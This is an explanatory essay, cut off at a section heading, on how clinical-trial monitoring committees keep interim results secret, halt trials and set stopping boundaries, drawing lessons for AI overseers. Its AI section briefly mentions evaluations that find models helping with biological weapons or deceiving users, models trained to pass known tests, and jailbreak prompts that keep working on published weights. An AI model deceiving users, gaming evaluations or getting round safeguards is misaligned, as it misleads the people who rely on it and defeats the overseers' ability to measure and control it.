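# How safety overseers can justify halting decisions without disclosing sensitive evidence: lessons from clinical-trial monitoring committees for AI

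## What is a monitoring committee, and what problem does it solve?

A monitoring committee, also called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), is a small group of outside experts that reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running and advises whether it should continue. Its members see results that the patients, their doctors and the trial's sponsor (the company or agency that runs the trial) do not. If the results look bad enough, the committee recommends stopping the trial, and everyone else has to respond well before the full evidence is public.

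An overseer is a person or body with the power to halt an activity on safety grounds, or to recommend a halt. People who lose something because of a halt, perhaps a treatment they hoped for or a large investment, want reasons. Sometimes those reasons rest on evidence that is sensitive because disclosing it would bias a study, help people do harm, or expose secrets or sources. Publishing such evidence causes the damage that secrecy was meant to prevent, but withholding it means asking for trust from outsiders who may be unable to tell a sound halt from a mistaken or self-interested one. Clinical trials have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1960s.

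### One trial from start to finish

In 2004 Pfizer began enrolling patients in ILLUMINATE, a trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, or "good", cholesterol. Pfizer invested nearly $1 billion in the drug (Berenson, 2006, *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, New York Times). By the end of 2005 the trial had enrolled 15,067 patients aged 45 to 75, all with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, a later study of the drug's harms.

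The researchers then randomly assigned the patients to two groups. American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that 7,533 received torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 received atorvastatin plus a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences and the drug being tested, so a later difference between them is evidence of the drug's effect. The trial was also double-blind, meaning neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The researchers planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years and count heart attacks, strokes, deaths from coronary disease and hospital stays for unstable angina.

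Hospitals report such events month by month. In many trials, a separate panel that is itself blind to treatment checks whether each reported event meets the trial's definition. The data accumulated so far are called interim data. Somebody has to compare the two groups before the trial ends, because otherwise a harmful treatment could go on killing patients for years. In most company trials, an independent statistician does this and prepares unblinded data (results shown separately for each treatment group) for the committee. A second statistician helps the sponsor run the trial and never sees the unblinded data. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, favours this arrangement but notes that the statistician who reports to the committee may know the trial less well than the one who designed it.

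The committee consists mostly of clinicians from the relevant specialty, with at least one biostatistician and sometimes an ethicist. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises that members have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee. It also describes how a meeting runs. In an open session, the committee discusses recruitment, dropouts and data quality with the sponsor and investigators. The sponsor then leaves, and the members and the reporting statistician review the unblinded data in a closed session. *Monitoring Committees*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, adds an optional executive session for the voting members alone and gives six to twelve months as the usual interval between meetings in a long trial. But ILLUMINATE's board reviewed the major events every month, according to Pink Sheet's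 *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006).

Most reviews by a data monitoring committee (DMC) end in a single sentence to the sponsor, such as the FDA's model wording, "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." About a month before its torcetrapib trial was halted, Pfizer received a similar message that there was no reason to stop, according to a research institute's statement in Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important new developments for heart disease in decades. The next day the committee held its monthly review and counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group.

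How much does a gap like that prove? Suppose that torcetrapib had no effect on survival. The groups were practically the same size, so each death would have been as likely to fall in one as in the other, like a coin toss. With 133 deaths in all, the gap between the groups would then have a standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance) of about the square root of 133, or 11.5. The actual gap was 31. Dividing the one by the other gives the z-score, the distance from "no difference" measured in standard errors:

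z = (82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) ≈ 2.7

The p-value converts this distance into the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the drug made no difference. For a z-score of 2.7 it is about 0.007. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96 on either side of zero. A p-value of 0.007 does not mean that the drug has a 0.7% chance of being harmless. The calculation also assumes a single look at the data. A board that looks every month is much more likely to see a low p-value by chance at some point, so trials usually set a stopping boundary in advance, which is the level of evidence at which the committee recommends a halt.

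Trial reports usually state the size of an effect as a hazard ratio, which is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the comparison group. The hazard is the rate at which an event is occurring at a given moment among patients who have not yet had it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. ILLUMINATE's final hazard ratio for death was 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19. Patients on torcetrapib therefore died at a rate about 58% higher than patients in the comparison group, and the data were compatible with an increase anywhere from 14% to 119%.

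The harm was small in absolute terms. By the board's last count, about 1.1% of the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 0.7% of the other patients. No doctor could have noticed this difference from their own patients. At the trial's London centre, for example, none of the 148 patients died. Detecting the danger required pooling the deaths from every hospital and sorting them by treatment, and only the board was allowed to do that.

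Pfizer, the sponsor, made its decision in less than a day. According to Berenson, the monitors telephoned a senior Pfizer scientist on Friday evening, the company's chief scientist heard at seven the next morning, and the executives were on a conference call by eight. Less than three hours later they decided to stop. The executives had the death totals, which nobody at the company had seen before, but they can hardly have had time to check them. That afternoon Pfizer began notifying hospitals on three continents, and that evening it announced that it was ending every torcetrapib trial and the drug's development. The announcement (Pfizer, 2006) gave the reason as "an imbalance of mortality and cardiovascular events" and contained no death counts, although these reached the press almost at once. In the same release, the chairman of the trial's steering committee said that the investigators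 were "very surprised".

The full results were published eleven months later, in November 2007. Until then, "a veil of secrecy" had surrounded the drug and the reasons for its failure, according to *Study torcetrapib ills not class effect* in the trade magazine MM&M. The results confirmed the excess of deaths but could not explain it. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood, which suggested a side effect peculiar to this drug, but the investigators could not rule out that raising HDL in this way was itself harmful. The board had based its case for the halt on a comparison of outcomes, and the cause of the deaths was still unknown a year later.

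A similar halt came in November 2023, when the German company Bayer stopped OCEANIC-AF, a trial comparing its new drug asundexian with apixaban, a standard blood thinner, in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The trial had enrolled 14,830 people in more than 35 countries, according to the European Society of Cardiology. Bayer's *OCEANIC-AF study stopped early due to lack of efficacy* (2023) cited the committee's recommendation and an "inferior efficacy" of asundexian. The figures came out nine months later, and the American College of Cardiology's *OCEANIC-AF* (2024) reports that 98 patients on asundexian had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, against 26 on apixaban. Major bleeding was less common on asundexian, with 17 cases against 53. A committee that saw only the bleeding data would have thought asundexian safer, which is a good argument for the FDA's advice that committees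 see results on benefit and harm together.

### Where the committees came from

The people who ran early randomised trials could see the results as they accumulated. *Early methodological developments for clinical trials* recounts that the US National Heart Institute started its first multicentre randomised trials, in rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease, in 1951. In the early trials, Ellenberg writes, the investigators or the funder usually monitored the data themselves, or left this to a steering committee chosen by the funder. Many people often knew the interim results, and there was no accepted numerical standard for when to stop. It was not uncommon to end a trial as soon as the difference between treatments first reached nominal significance, so some of the benefits announced were bound to be due to chance.

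The change came with the Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling patients in 1965 and compared five cholesterol-modifying drugs with placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. It had 53 clinical sites, and the institute was unsure how to govern a trial that large. The trial already had a Policy Board of respected outside scientists when, in 1967, the institute commissioned a wider report on how to organise such studies. It is now known as the Greenberg report, after Bernard Greenberg, who chaired the group that wrote it. The report called a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the study "almost essential", and asked for a way to end a trial early if the accumulating data answered the question sooner than expected or showed that the study could not achieve its aims. As the FDA summarises the reasoning, somebody has to look at interim results to keep patients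 safe, but people close to a trial cannot be fully objective about them.

Until then the project's own investigators had received the outcome data as they accumulated. In April 1968 the Policy Board recommended ending this access and setting up a Safety Monitoring Committee to review the data instead. This first committee was hardly independent by present standards. DeMets and colleagues list its members as staff of the institute and the data centre, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, the head of the electrocardiogram reading centre, and one outside statistician. More outsiders joined later. The committee reported safety concerns to the Policy Board, which advised the institute.

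Almost all later trials funded by the institute adopted a separate committee of this kind, and other US health institutes developed their own versions. *The Role of SDAC in Health Model* (2019) describes how the Greenberg layout was adapted for industry. Companies began using committees in more of their trials in the 1990s, especially for diseases that kill or disable. In the same period, statisticians were developing better methods for repeated looks at the data. Since 2006, committees have spread to trials in rare diseases, trials in newborns and early-phase trials.

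### Who decides

The FDA says explicitly that the committee usually advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision. US rules do not require most trials to have a committee. FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research that enrols patients without their consent, for instance because they arrive unconscious. For other trials, the FDA "strongly recommends" a committee where patients risk death or serious illness. This recommendation is in a non-binding guidance document that the FDA still listed as a draft in July 2026.

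A sponsor still may not conceal bad news. It must investigate a committee's safety recommendation as potentially reportable to the regulator. After the trial, the FDA may ask for the committee's records, including minutes of closed sessions, and the data sets behind each interim analysis. The committee works in secret, knowing that the FDA may later check what it saw.

Sponsors can also pressure a committee before it decides what to recommend. Ellenberg describes this in the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large US trials. Staff of the government institute that sponsored the trials saw the interim data, took full part in the monitoring sessions and would not let the committee discuss its recommendations without them. At times they pressed it on what to recommend. According to a 2009 account of the institute's procedures, when the institute disliked a recommendation, it worked with the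 committee on a revised one that it would accept. Ellenberg objects that this undermines the idea of an independent committee, particularly when the outside experts depend on the same government for their research money. The institute later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff. Ellenberg's objection seems right, because if the sponsor helps shape the advice, outsiders who have to take a halt on trust cannot tell whose judgement it reflects.

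### The same problem in AI

In AI, several kinds of overseer may hold evidence of danger that they cannot publish. A developer's tests may show that a model gives working help with a biological weapon, and publishing the transcripts would give readers the same help. An outside evaluator may find the same thing but be bound by a confidentiality agreement. A company's board may be acting on what employees told it in private, and a government may be acting on intelligence that would reveal its source. Any of them may want to halt a training run, a release or a system already in use, and engineers, customers and investors will then ask why. Trial committees could count on their evidence becoming safe to publish. ILLUMINATE's death counts stopped being sensitive when the trial ended, and within a year any cardiologist could read them and judge whether the trial's monitoring board had been right.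 Instructions for making a pathogen remain just as dangerous after a halt, so an AI overseer may never be able to publish its evidence.

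## Why is the evidence kept secret, and should it be?

Trial committees keep interim data secret because early results are unreliable and people act on them anyway. If doctors, patients or the sponsor change what they do, the trial may never answer its question.

### How a leak damages a trial

Early estimates of a drug's effect are imprecise because the precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on how many events (deaths, strokes or whatever the trial counts) have occurred. With two equal groups and d events in total, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√d. If a drug has no effect, the true ratio is 1. After 94 events, 95% of trials of such a drug would give an estimate between 0.67 and 1.50. After 378 events, the range narrows to between 0.82 and 1.22. About one in twelve ineffective drugs would appear to prevent at least a quarter of events at the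 earlier count, compared with about one in 400 at the later one.

*Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of VALUE, a trial that compared the blood-pressure drugs valsartan and amlodipine in more than 15,000 patients. By August 2000, 178 patients on valsartan had died, against 141 on amlodipine, a gap just past the conventional threshold for statistical significance (z = 2.1). A doctor who had seen those figures would have had good reason to take patients off valsartan. By the end of 2003, however, 841 patients on valsartan and 818 on amlodipine had died, and the valsartan group had developed fewer new cases of diabetes.

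Frequent looks at the data make this worse. The result that gets out is often the most striking one, and it is striking partly by chance, so later results tend to be less extreme and closer to the truth. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Early results can also stop patients from joining a trial. At Princess Margaret Hospital, investigators in a trial of radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer routinely received interim results. These showed no trend in survival, and enrolment dwindled, ending at 125 patients. The early impression was right, but the trial was too small to prove it. The investigators also claimed a benefit in one subgroup, which a later trial did not confirm.

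Patients who learn a trial's interim results may change treatment. When interim data showed that sorafenib, a kidney cancer drug, slowed tumour growth, patients on placebo could switch to it. Fleming and colleagues conclude that the final results could no longer show whether sorafenib prolonged life. Suppose, in another trial, that 10% of patients on placebo would have a heart attack and that the drug cuts this to 8%. If half the placebo group switches to the drug at the outset, that group's rate falls to 9%, and the measured benefit shrinks from two percentage points to one. Switching hides harm in the same way, so a leak during a safety trial can make a dangerous drug look acceptable.

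Even after treatment ends, a doctor who thinks the answer is known may choose other treatments or judge doubtful events differently, or follow patients up less carefully. According to the FDA, keeping the sponsor blind to the results also lets it change the trial in response to outside news without biasing it. The agency treats data separated by group as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B.

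Some committees keep the data from regulators too. During RECOVERY, a large trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, the UK medicines regulator asked the committee several times to suspend recruitment or share unblinded figures on deaths. The committee kept the figures confidential, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. It argued that regulators can review a trial more objectively if they have taken no part in monitoring it.

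### The LIGHT trial

The best-known leak concerned Contrave, an obesity drug that combines naltrexone with the antidepressant bupropion. The FDA initially declined to approve it because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and required a trial of its effects on the heart. That trial, LIGHT, assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at 266 US centres to Contrave or placebo (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*).

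LIGHT was a noninferiority trial, designed to show that the drug was not worse than placebo by more than a stated margin. After about a quarter of the planned 378 events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths), the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 2.0, which would rule out a doubling of risk and allow approval. By the end of the trial, the limit had to be below 1.4. A small team at the sponsor, Orexigen, would see the early result to apply for approval, while the company's business leaders and everyone running the trial would stay blind to it.

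The monitoring committee released the early result to Orexigen in November 2013. There had been 59 events on placebo and 35 on Contrave, a hazard ratio of 0.59. This ruled out a doubling of risk, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2014. By then Orexigen had shared the result with more than 100 people, including its chief executive, according to Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* (2015). The FDA decided that LIGHT could no longer settle the safety question and required a second trial, but encouraged the company to finish LIGHT.

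On March 3, 2015, Orexigen made the result public in a filing to the US financial regulator about a new patent, which claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk and contained the interim figures. *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (BioCentury, 2015) reports that Orexigen's shares rose 32% and that the trial's lead investigator, Steven Nissen, called the release "strictly forbidden". The FDA described the data as "far too unreliable" for any further conclusion about the drug's effect on the heart (quoted in *Premature Revelation*, The Medicine Maker). Orexigen defended the release by citing its duties to shareholders and to other regulators. Sales of Contrave rose despite the warnings.

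On the same day, March 3, the trial's statisticians completed the planned analysis at half of the expected events. The apparent benefit had almost gone:

| Point in the trial | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95%) |
| 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7%) |
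| End of study, at 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7%) |

The counts are cumulative, which hides how sharply the trend turned. Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* reports 43 events on placebo and 55 on Contrave between the 25% and 50% analyses. From the 25% analysis to the end of the study, the totals were 65 and 84. That gap has a z-score of about 1.6, so it is weak evidence that Contrave does harm, but it plainly contradicts a 41% reduction in risk. The early data also gave reason for doubt. There were 19 cardiovascular deaths on placebo and 5 on Contrave, but 12 of the 19 and one of the 5 were among patients who had already stopped taking their tablets, so the drug can hardly explain that part of the difference.

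The steering committee, which Nissen chaired, voted unanimously in late March to end the trial and publish its findings, according to Evidence-Based Diabetes Management. Orexigen then spent six weeks rejecting draft press releases. Nissen and colleagues, however, date the recommendation to May 12, the day the companies announced the end of LIGHT without giving new figures. Minutes later Nissen's employer, the Cleveland Clinic, published the 50% results on its own, in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Orexigen replied that it would not release data without seeing the full data set. Its shares fell from $6.86 to $5.02 in two days.

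The second trial also ended early, in 2016, according to the European Medicines Agency. In March 2025 the agency still considered the drug's effect on the heart uncertain for patients who take it for more than 12 months. According to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06098079*, a third trial began in January 2024 and should finish in January 2029, almost fourteen years after LIGHT stopped.

It is less clear whether the leak changed what patients in the trial did. Darren McGuire, a member of the monitoring committee, had expected mass defections. Patients might leave after good news because they feared being on placebo, or after bad news because they feared the drug. But three months after the release, he had seen no change in the dropout rate. One reason may be that few patients were still on treatment. Two years after joining, only 27% of the Contrave group and 17% of the placebo group were still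 taking their tablets. McGuire thought LIGHT was still producing valuable data when it ended. Nissen believed the trial could have survived a hundred insiders knowing the results, but not their publication, whereas the FDA thought the insiders' knowledge was enough to disqualify it. LIGHT is therefore strong evidence that early results mislead investors and prescribers, but only weak evidence that a leak makes patients leave.

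Secrecy also made the damage harder to repair. Orexigen had published a favorable figure that was already out of date. The monitoring committee had a more recent one but had promised to keep it confidential, so for ten weeks the public could see only the misleading result.

### The case for open data

In 2001 Richard Lilford and colleagues argued in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that interim data should be public. They wrote that a system that "perpetuates ignorance" breaks Kant's rule against using people merely as a means (quoted in Fleming and colleagues). In 1999 Lilford, Edwards and Braunholtz had told a conference that the evidence that openness would change medical practice too soon was "neither convincing nor consistent".

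Their best argument concerns informed consent. A patient who joins a trial in its third year agrees to be assigned a treatment at random, on the understanding that nobody knows which is better. By then, the committee may have seen results that favour one treatment, but not strongly enough to stop the trial. Many patients would presumably want to know this before agreeing. Bird (2001), in *Dissemination of decisions on interim analyses needs wider debate*, lists other grounds in Lilford's case, including freedom of information and a better public understanding of uncertainty, but notes that Lilford does not explain how trials would have to change.

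Bird suggests letting patients choose their odds of getting each treatment. Someone who leans towards treatment B could accept a 70% chance of getting it, while an undecided patient would take even odds. Treatments can still be compared fairly among patients who chose the same odds, and any shift in patients' choices after a disclosure would show how they had understood the data. Bird knew of no trial that had tried this since the idea appeared in 1994.

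A few trials have deliberately released interim results. QUARTZ, a trial of radiotherapy for lung cancer that had spread to the brain, did so because it was recruiting too slowly and faced closure. GRIT, which compared two strategies for delivering babies who were growing poorly in the womb, planned regular releases from the start. According to *Interim results in clinical trials*, both tested widely used treatments that doctors disagreed about. Neither resembles a company's trial of a new drug, where the company has a large financial stake in the result.

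The best figures on how far interim results can be trusted come from a 2018 study by Woloshin and colleagues, as summarised by MDedge. It compared 73 pairs of interim and final publications and found that the conclusions held in 79% of cases and changed significantly in 21%. Critics of secrecy can cite the first figure and its defenders the second. However, the comparison includes only interim results that someone chose to publish, and only 61% of the trials more than a year past their completion date had published final results.

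Fleming and colleagues reply that withholding unreliable data does not perpetuate ignorance, because such data are not yet knowledge. They add that many patients join trials partly to help others, so their contribution is wasted if a leak ruins the trial. A defender of secrecy can also say that patients are not deceived if the consent form tells them that only the committee will see the interim results, and that they are no worse off than patients outside the trial, who do not have those results either.

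One of Fleming's examples also supports Lilford's position. In 1998 a European trial reported that the drug betaseron slowed multiple sclerosis, which had progressed in 39% of treated patients and 50% of those on placebo. A similar North American trial was halfway through and had so far shown no benefit. Its committee released no data and told investigators that the trial was still worth finishing. The trial finished on time and found no benefit, with progression in 36% of treated patients and 34% of those on placebo. Fleming takes this to show that committees can correct a misleading report from elsewhere without publishing interim results. But patients also stayed in the trial after hearing that the drug worked, which opponents of openness say they will not do.

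The defence of secrecy is convincing when the trend is weak, but less so when the results have almost reached the stopping boundary, because a patient who joins then gives up something of real value. Whether the secrecy is fair therefore depends on where the boundary is set.

A committee can also disclose part of what it knows. In 1994 the drug company Syntex reported that oral ganciclovir had prevented a viral disease in its trial of people with HIV. The committee of a second trial had seen little sign of this, and feared that patients on placebo would leave the trial. It recommended informing patients, doctors and ethics boards by letter that the second trial's results "did not support the conclusions" of the Syntex study. The second trial continued for another year and found no meaningful benefit.

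### What trial professionals would share

Sponsors sometimes ask for a single number instead of the data. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which was funding a trial of warfarin added to aspirin, asked the monitoring committee for the trial's conditional power before deciding on further funding. Conditional power is the probability that a trial will end with a positive result, given the data so far. The committee refused because a high or low figure would have revealed the trend in the results. The trial's leaders then asked more than two dozen experienced trialists whether a sponsor should receive such information, and all of them said no.

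That case prompted a review, *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017), which found 162 publications that discussed sharing interim results outside the committee. Of these, 71 opposed sharing, 73 opposed it except in cases such as a threat to patients' safety or to the trial's completion, and 18 favoured it. These counts mostly reflect opinion, since 129 of the publications gave only opinions and six were surveys.

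Practice has been looser than these opinions suggest. In one of the six surveys, from 2001 and 2002, 17 funders, regulators and other research bodies described who could see interim data. All gave access to somebody outside the committee, and seven gave it to everyone except the participants. In another survey, from 2011, all 40 biostatisticians said the sponsor should be kept blind, but only 78% of lead investigators and 63% of the community representatives on ethics boards agreed.

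Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, asked members of two professional societies which figures a committee should release. Only 371 of about 3,136 people (12%) responded, many of them statisticians, and 169 responses were incomplete or blank. Of those who answered the relevant question, 64% would share the combined event rate, which is the proportion of patients in all treatment groups who have had an event. 54% would give it to the steering committee, 39% to the sponsor, 31% to the investigators and 24% to the funder. Between 61% and 64% opposed releasing each of three other figures, the event rate in the control group and two versions of conditional power.

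Borg Debono and colleagues advise against sharing even the event rate for both groups combined. Suppose earlier studies lead everyone to expect events in 12% of the control group, and the combined rate in two equal groups is 10%. Outsiders will infer a rate of 8% on the new drug, although the control patients may instead be healthier than expected.

Data sharing between committees has more support. In *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science*, Chalmers, Altman and colleagues (2013) argue that a committee may need unpublished interim results from other trials to protect its own patients. A large British project on monitoring committees reported near unanimity in favour of confidentiality, but its summary, *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), listed "open" monitoring as a subject for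 further research.

### How long secrets last in AI

Evidence about AI is kept secret for several reasons, which last for very different lengths of time. Safety tests are the closest to clinical trials, because secrecy there also protects a measurement. An evaluator might give a model tasks it has never seen to find out whether it deceives users or helps with dangerous work. If the evaluator publishes the tasks, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass without being any safer. Developers can also train their models to pass a test they know. This secrecy can end when the evaluator retires the test, but there is no fixed date for that, and an evaluator who wants to compare successive models on the same tasks has a reason to postpone it.

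Trade secrets usually lose their value as competitors catch up. In a fast-moving industry, details of how a company trained a model may matter for only a few years, so an overseer could agree in advance to publish them after a delay. The developer has a commercial interest in claiming that as much information as possible is a trade secret, so overseers should be especially sceptical of this reason for secrecy.

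Evidence from a whistleblower can stay sensitive for the length of that person's career. A report may identify its author even without a name, for instance if only four people attended the meeting it describes. The secrecy can end earlier if the whistleblower agrees to be named. An overseer may also be able to confirm the claim from documents that many employees had, and then publish those without exposing anyone.

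Intelligence can stay secret for longer still. A government might learn of a dangerous training run from an intercepted message, and the method of interception remains useful until the target discovers it. An informant may be at risk for life. US rules on classified information reflect these differences. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, provides for the automatic release of most historically valuable records after 25 years, with exemptions that mostly end after 50. Agencies can protect information for longer if it would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

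Evidence that would help an attacker varies most in how long it stays dangerous. A flaw in ordinary software is much less dangerous once the maker has fixed it and users have installed the update. A prompt that gets round a model's safeguards stops working once the developer blocks it, if the model runs only on the developer's computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep an old copy, and the prompt may work on it indefinitely. Instructions for making a pathogen could become more dangerous with time, as laboratory equipment gets cheaper and more people can follow them.

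One file may contain several of these kinds of evidence. The record of a biological weapons test, for example, might include the evaluator's questions, the developer's safeguards and the model's answers. An overseer could release the questions when the test is retired and the description of the safeguards after a few years, but might have to withhold the answers permanently. It would help to record why each item is secret and what event would end the secrecy, because otherwise the whole file is likely to stay closed for as long as its most dangerous item has to.

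## How do trials fix in advance how much evidence is enough to stop?

Before a trial begins, its statisticians choose how often they are willing to find a difference between two treatments when there is none, usually 5% of the time. They then work out how strong the evidence must be at each interim look to stop the trial, while keeping the error rate at that level for the trial as a whole. These thresholds form the stopping boundary, typically a list of z-scores, one for each look. The FDA wants the committee and the trial's leaders to agree on the boundary, and the sponsor to write it into both the committee's charter and the trial's analysis plan.

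### Why repeated looks mislead

If a drug has no effect, a single test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, a z-score beyond 1.96. Repeating the test at every committee meeting raises that chance. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), the probability of at least one false positive is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14.2% with five and 24.8% with twenty. A board that meets every month, as the one for torcetrapib did, reaches twenty looks in less than two years. With no limit on the number of looks, the probability reaches 100%, so a committee that kept testing would eventually have grounds to stop any trial.

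Five tests on five separate groups of patients would give at least one false positive 22.6% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the z-score usually changes little between meetings. This overlap lowers the error rate less when the looks include very different amounts of data. If a committee looks after 10 patients and again after 10,000, the early data hardly affect the later result, and the error rate is about the same as for two separate trials (9.75%).

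### Three ways to draw the boundary

A hypothetical trial will end after 500 deaths, with an interim analysis after every 100. That total gives it about a 90% chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate by a quarter. If 120 patients on placebo and 80 on the drug have died by the second analysis, the z-score, calculated as for torcetrapib, is 40/√200, or about 2.8.

To set a boundary, statisticians need to know how z-scores at different looks are related. The calculation is easier with a rescaled version called the B-value:

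B(t) = √t × Z(t)

Here t is the information fraction, which is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned. At the second look t is 0.4 and B is 1.79. In this trial B is the gap in deaths divided by √500, so it is a running total, and its change between two looks does not depend on earlier results. If the drug has no effect, each change is a normally distributed random number with mean zero and variance equal to the increase in t. From this, statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug would cross any given set of thresholds, and adjust the thresholds until that rate is 5%.

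Many sets of thresholds satisfy that condition. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same z-score at every look. For five looks, the threshold c has to satisfy

P(|Z₁| < c, |Z₂| < c, … , |Z₅| < c) = 0.95

which gives c = 2.41. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that amounts to using the same B-value at every look. For five looks this value is 2.04. Since Z = B/√t, the z-score needed at look number i is 2.04/√(i/5), or 4.56/√i. In the imaginary trial, a gap of 46 deaths is enough to stop at any look, whether 100 patients have died or 500.

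The oldest of these methods, named after John Haybittle and Richard Peto, needs almost no calculation. The committee stops early only if z reaches 3, and the final test uses the ordinary 1.96. A useless drug reaches 3 at any one look 0.27% of the time, so four interim looks add at most about one percentage point to the 5% false-positive rate. A later version removes this excess by making the final test slightly stricter.

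The table gives the z-score needed at each look and, in brackets, the smallest gap in deaths that would reach it in the imaginary trial.

| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.41 (26) | 4.56 (46) | 3 (30) |
| 2 | 200 | 2.41 (36) | 3.23 (46) | 3 (44) |
| 3 | 300 | 2.41 (42) | 2.63 (46) | 3 (52) |
| 4 | 400 | 2.41 (50) | 2.28 (46) | 3 (60) |
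| 5 | 500 | 2.41 (54) | 2.04 (46) | 1.96 (44) |

With 120 deaths on placebo and 80 on the drug at the second look, the test statistic is 2.8. A committee using Pocock's boundary of 2.41 would recommend stopping. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at that look is 3.23, so the trial would continue. It would then stop at the third look if at least 53 of the next 100 deaths were on placebo. The chance of that is about 94% if the drug works as well as it has seemed to, and about 31% if it does nothing. Waiting for the third look therefore gives some protection against a false positive, but if the drug works, about 20 more patients would die on placebo than on the drug during the wait.

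Some results are strong enough to stop a trial under almost any rule. A French and American trial tested whether the drug AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 of a planned 636 births, 13 babies in the AZT group were infected, against 40 in the placebo group. The z-score was 4.03, enough to cross all three boundaries at any look after the first.

If a trial using Pocock's boundary runs to its planned end, it needs stronger evidence at the final analysis than a trial with no interim looks. A final z-score of 2.2 would count as a success in a trial with no interim looks but fails under Pocock's boundary. The trial has to be larger to make up for this. In an example from the University of Washington lecture, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients in each group. With four looks (three interim and one final), it needs 168 under a boundary of the O'Brien-Fleming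 type and 195 under one of the Pocock type. Pocock later advised against his own method. Another reason to be strict early on is that staff may still be learning how to run the trial, and the first data may contain more mistakes.

Haybittle-Peto has a different weakness, because its threshold drops suddenly at the end. Suppose that at the fourth look there have been 58 fewer deaths on the drug than on placebo. The z-score is 2.9, so the trial continues. If 56 of the last 100 deaths are then on the drug and 44 on placebo, the gap shrinks to 46 and z falls to 2.06, which now counts as proof of benefit. It is hard to see why bad results should convince a committee that was unconvinced before. This cannot happen under O'Brien-Fleming, because the gap needed never falls.

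### Letting the schedule change

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original methods assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. Real committees meet when their members are free, and patients do not die on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by fixing the rate at which a trial may use up its permitted error, which statisticians call alpha, instead of fixing the thresholds themselves. Their most popular formula is

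α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives the permitted chance of having wrongly declared a benefit by information fraction t. It rises from zero at the start to 2.5% at the end. (The other half of the usual 5% is for wrongly declaring harm.)

The lecture works through a trial planned for 200 deaths, in which the committee happens to meet after 58 deaths and again after 110:

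| Deaths so far | Information fraction | Alpha spent so far | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.29 | 0.003% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.5% | 1.97 |

The statistician sets the threshold for the first look at the z-score that a useless drug would have a 0.003% chance of exceeding. The statistician then keeps that threshold and sets a second one so that a useless drug would have a 0.25% total chance of crossing at either look. If the committee had met after 100 deaths instead of 110, the same formula would have given a slightly higher threshold.

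The resulting thresholds resemble O'Brien and Fleming's. Lan and DeMets imitated Pocock's thresholds with the function 0.025 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which spends alpha much faster. After 58 deaths, it would already have spent an alpha of 1%, and a z-score of about 2.32 would have been enough to stop.

Because the formula fixes only the spending, a committee can add a meeting without breaking the rules, but the guarantee holds only if the timing of meetings does not depend on the results. A committee that meets early because the drug seems to be doing well is likely to see results that chance has made look better than the drug's true effect.

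### Why harm needs less proof

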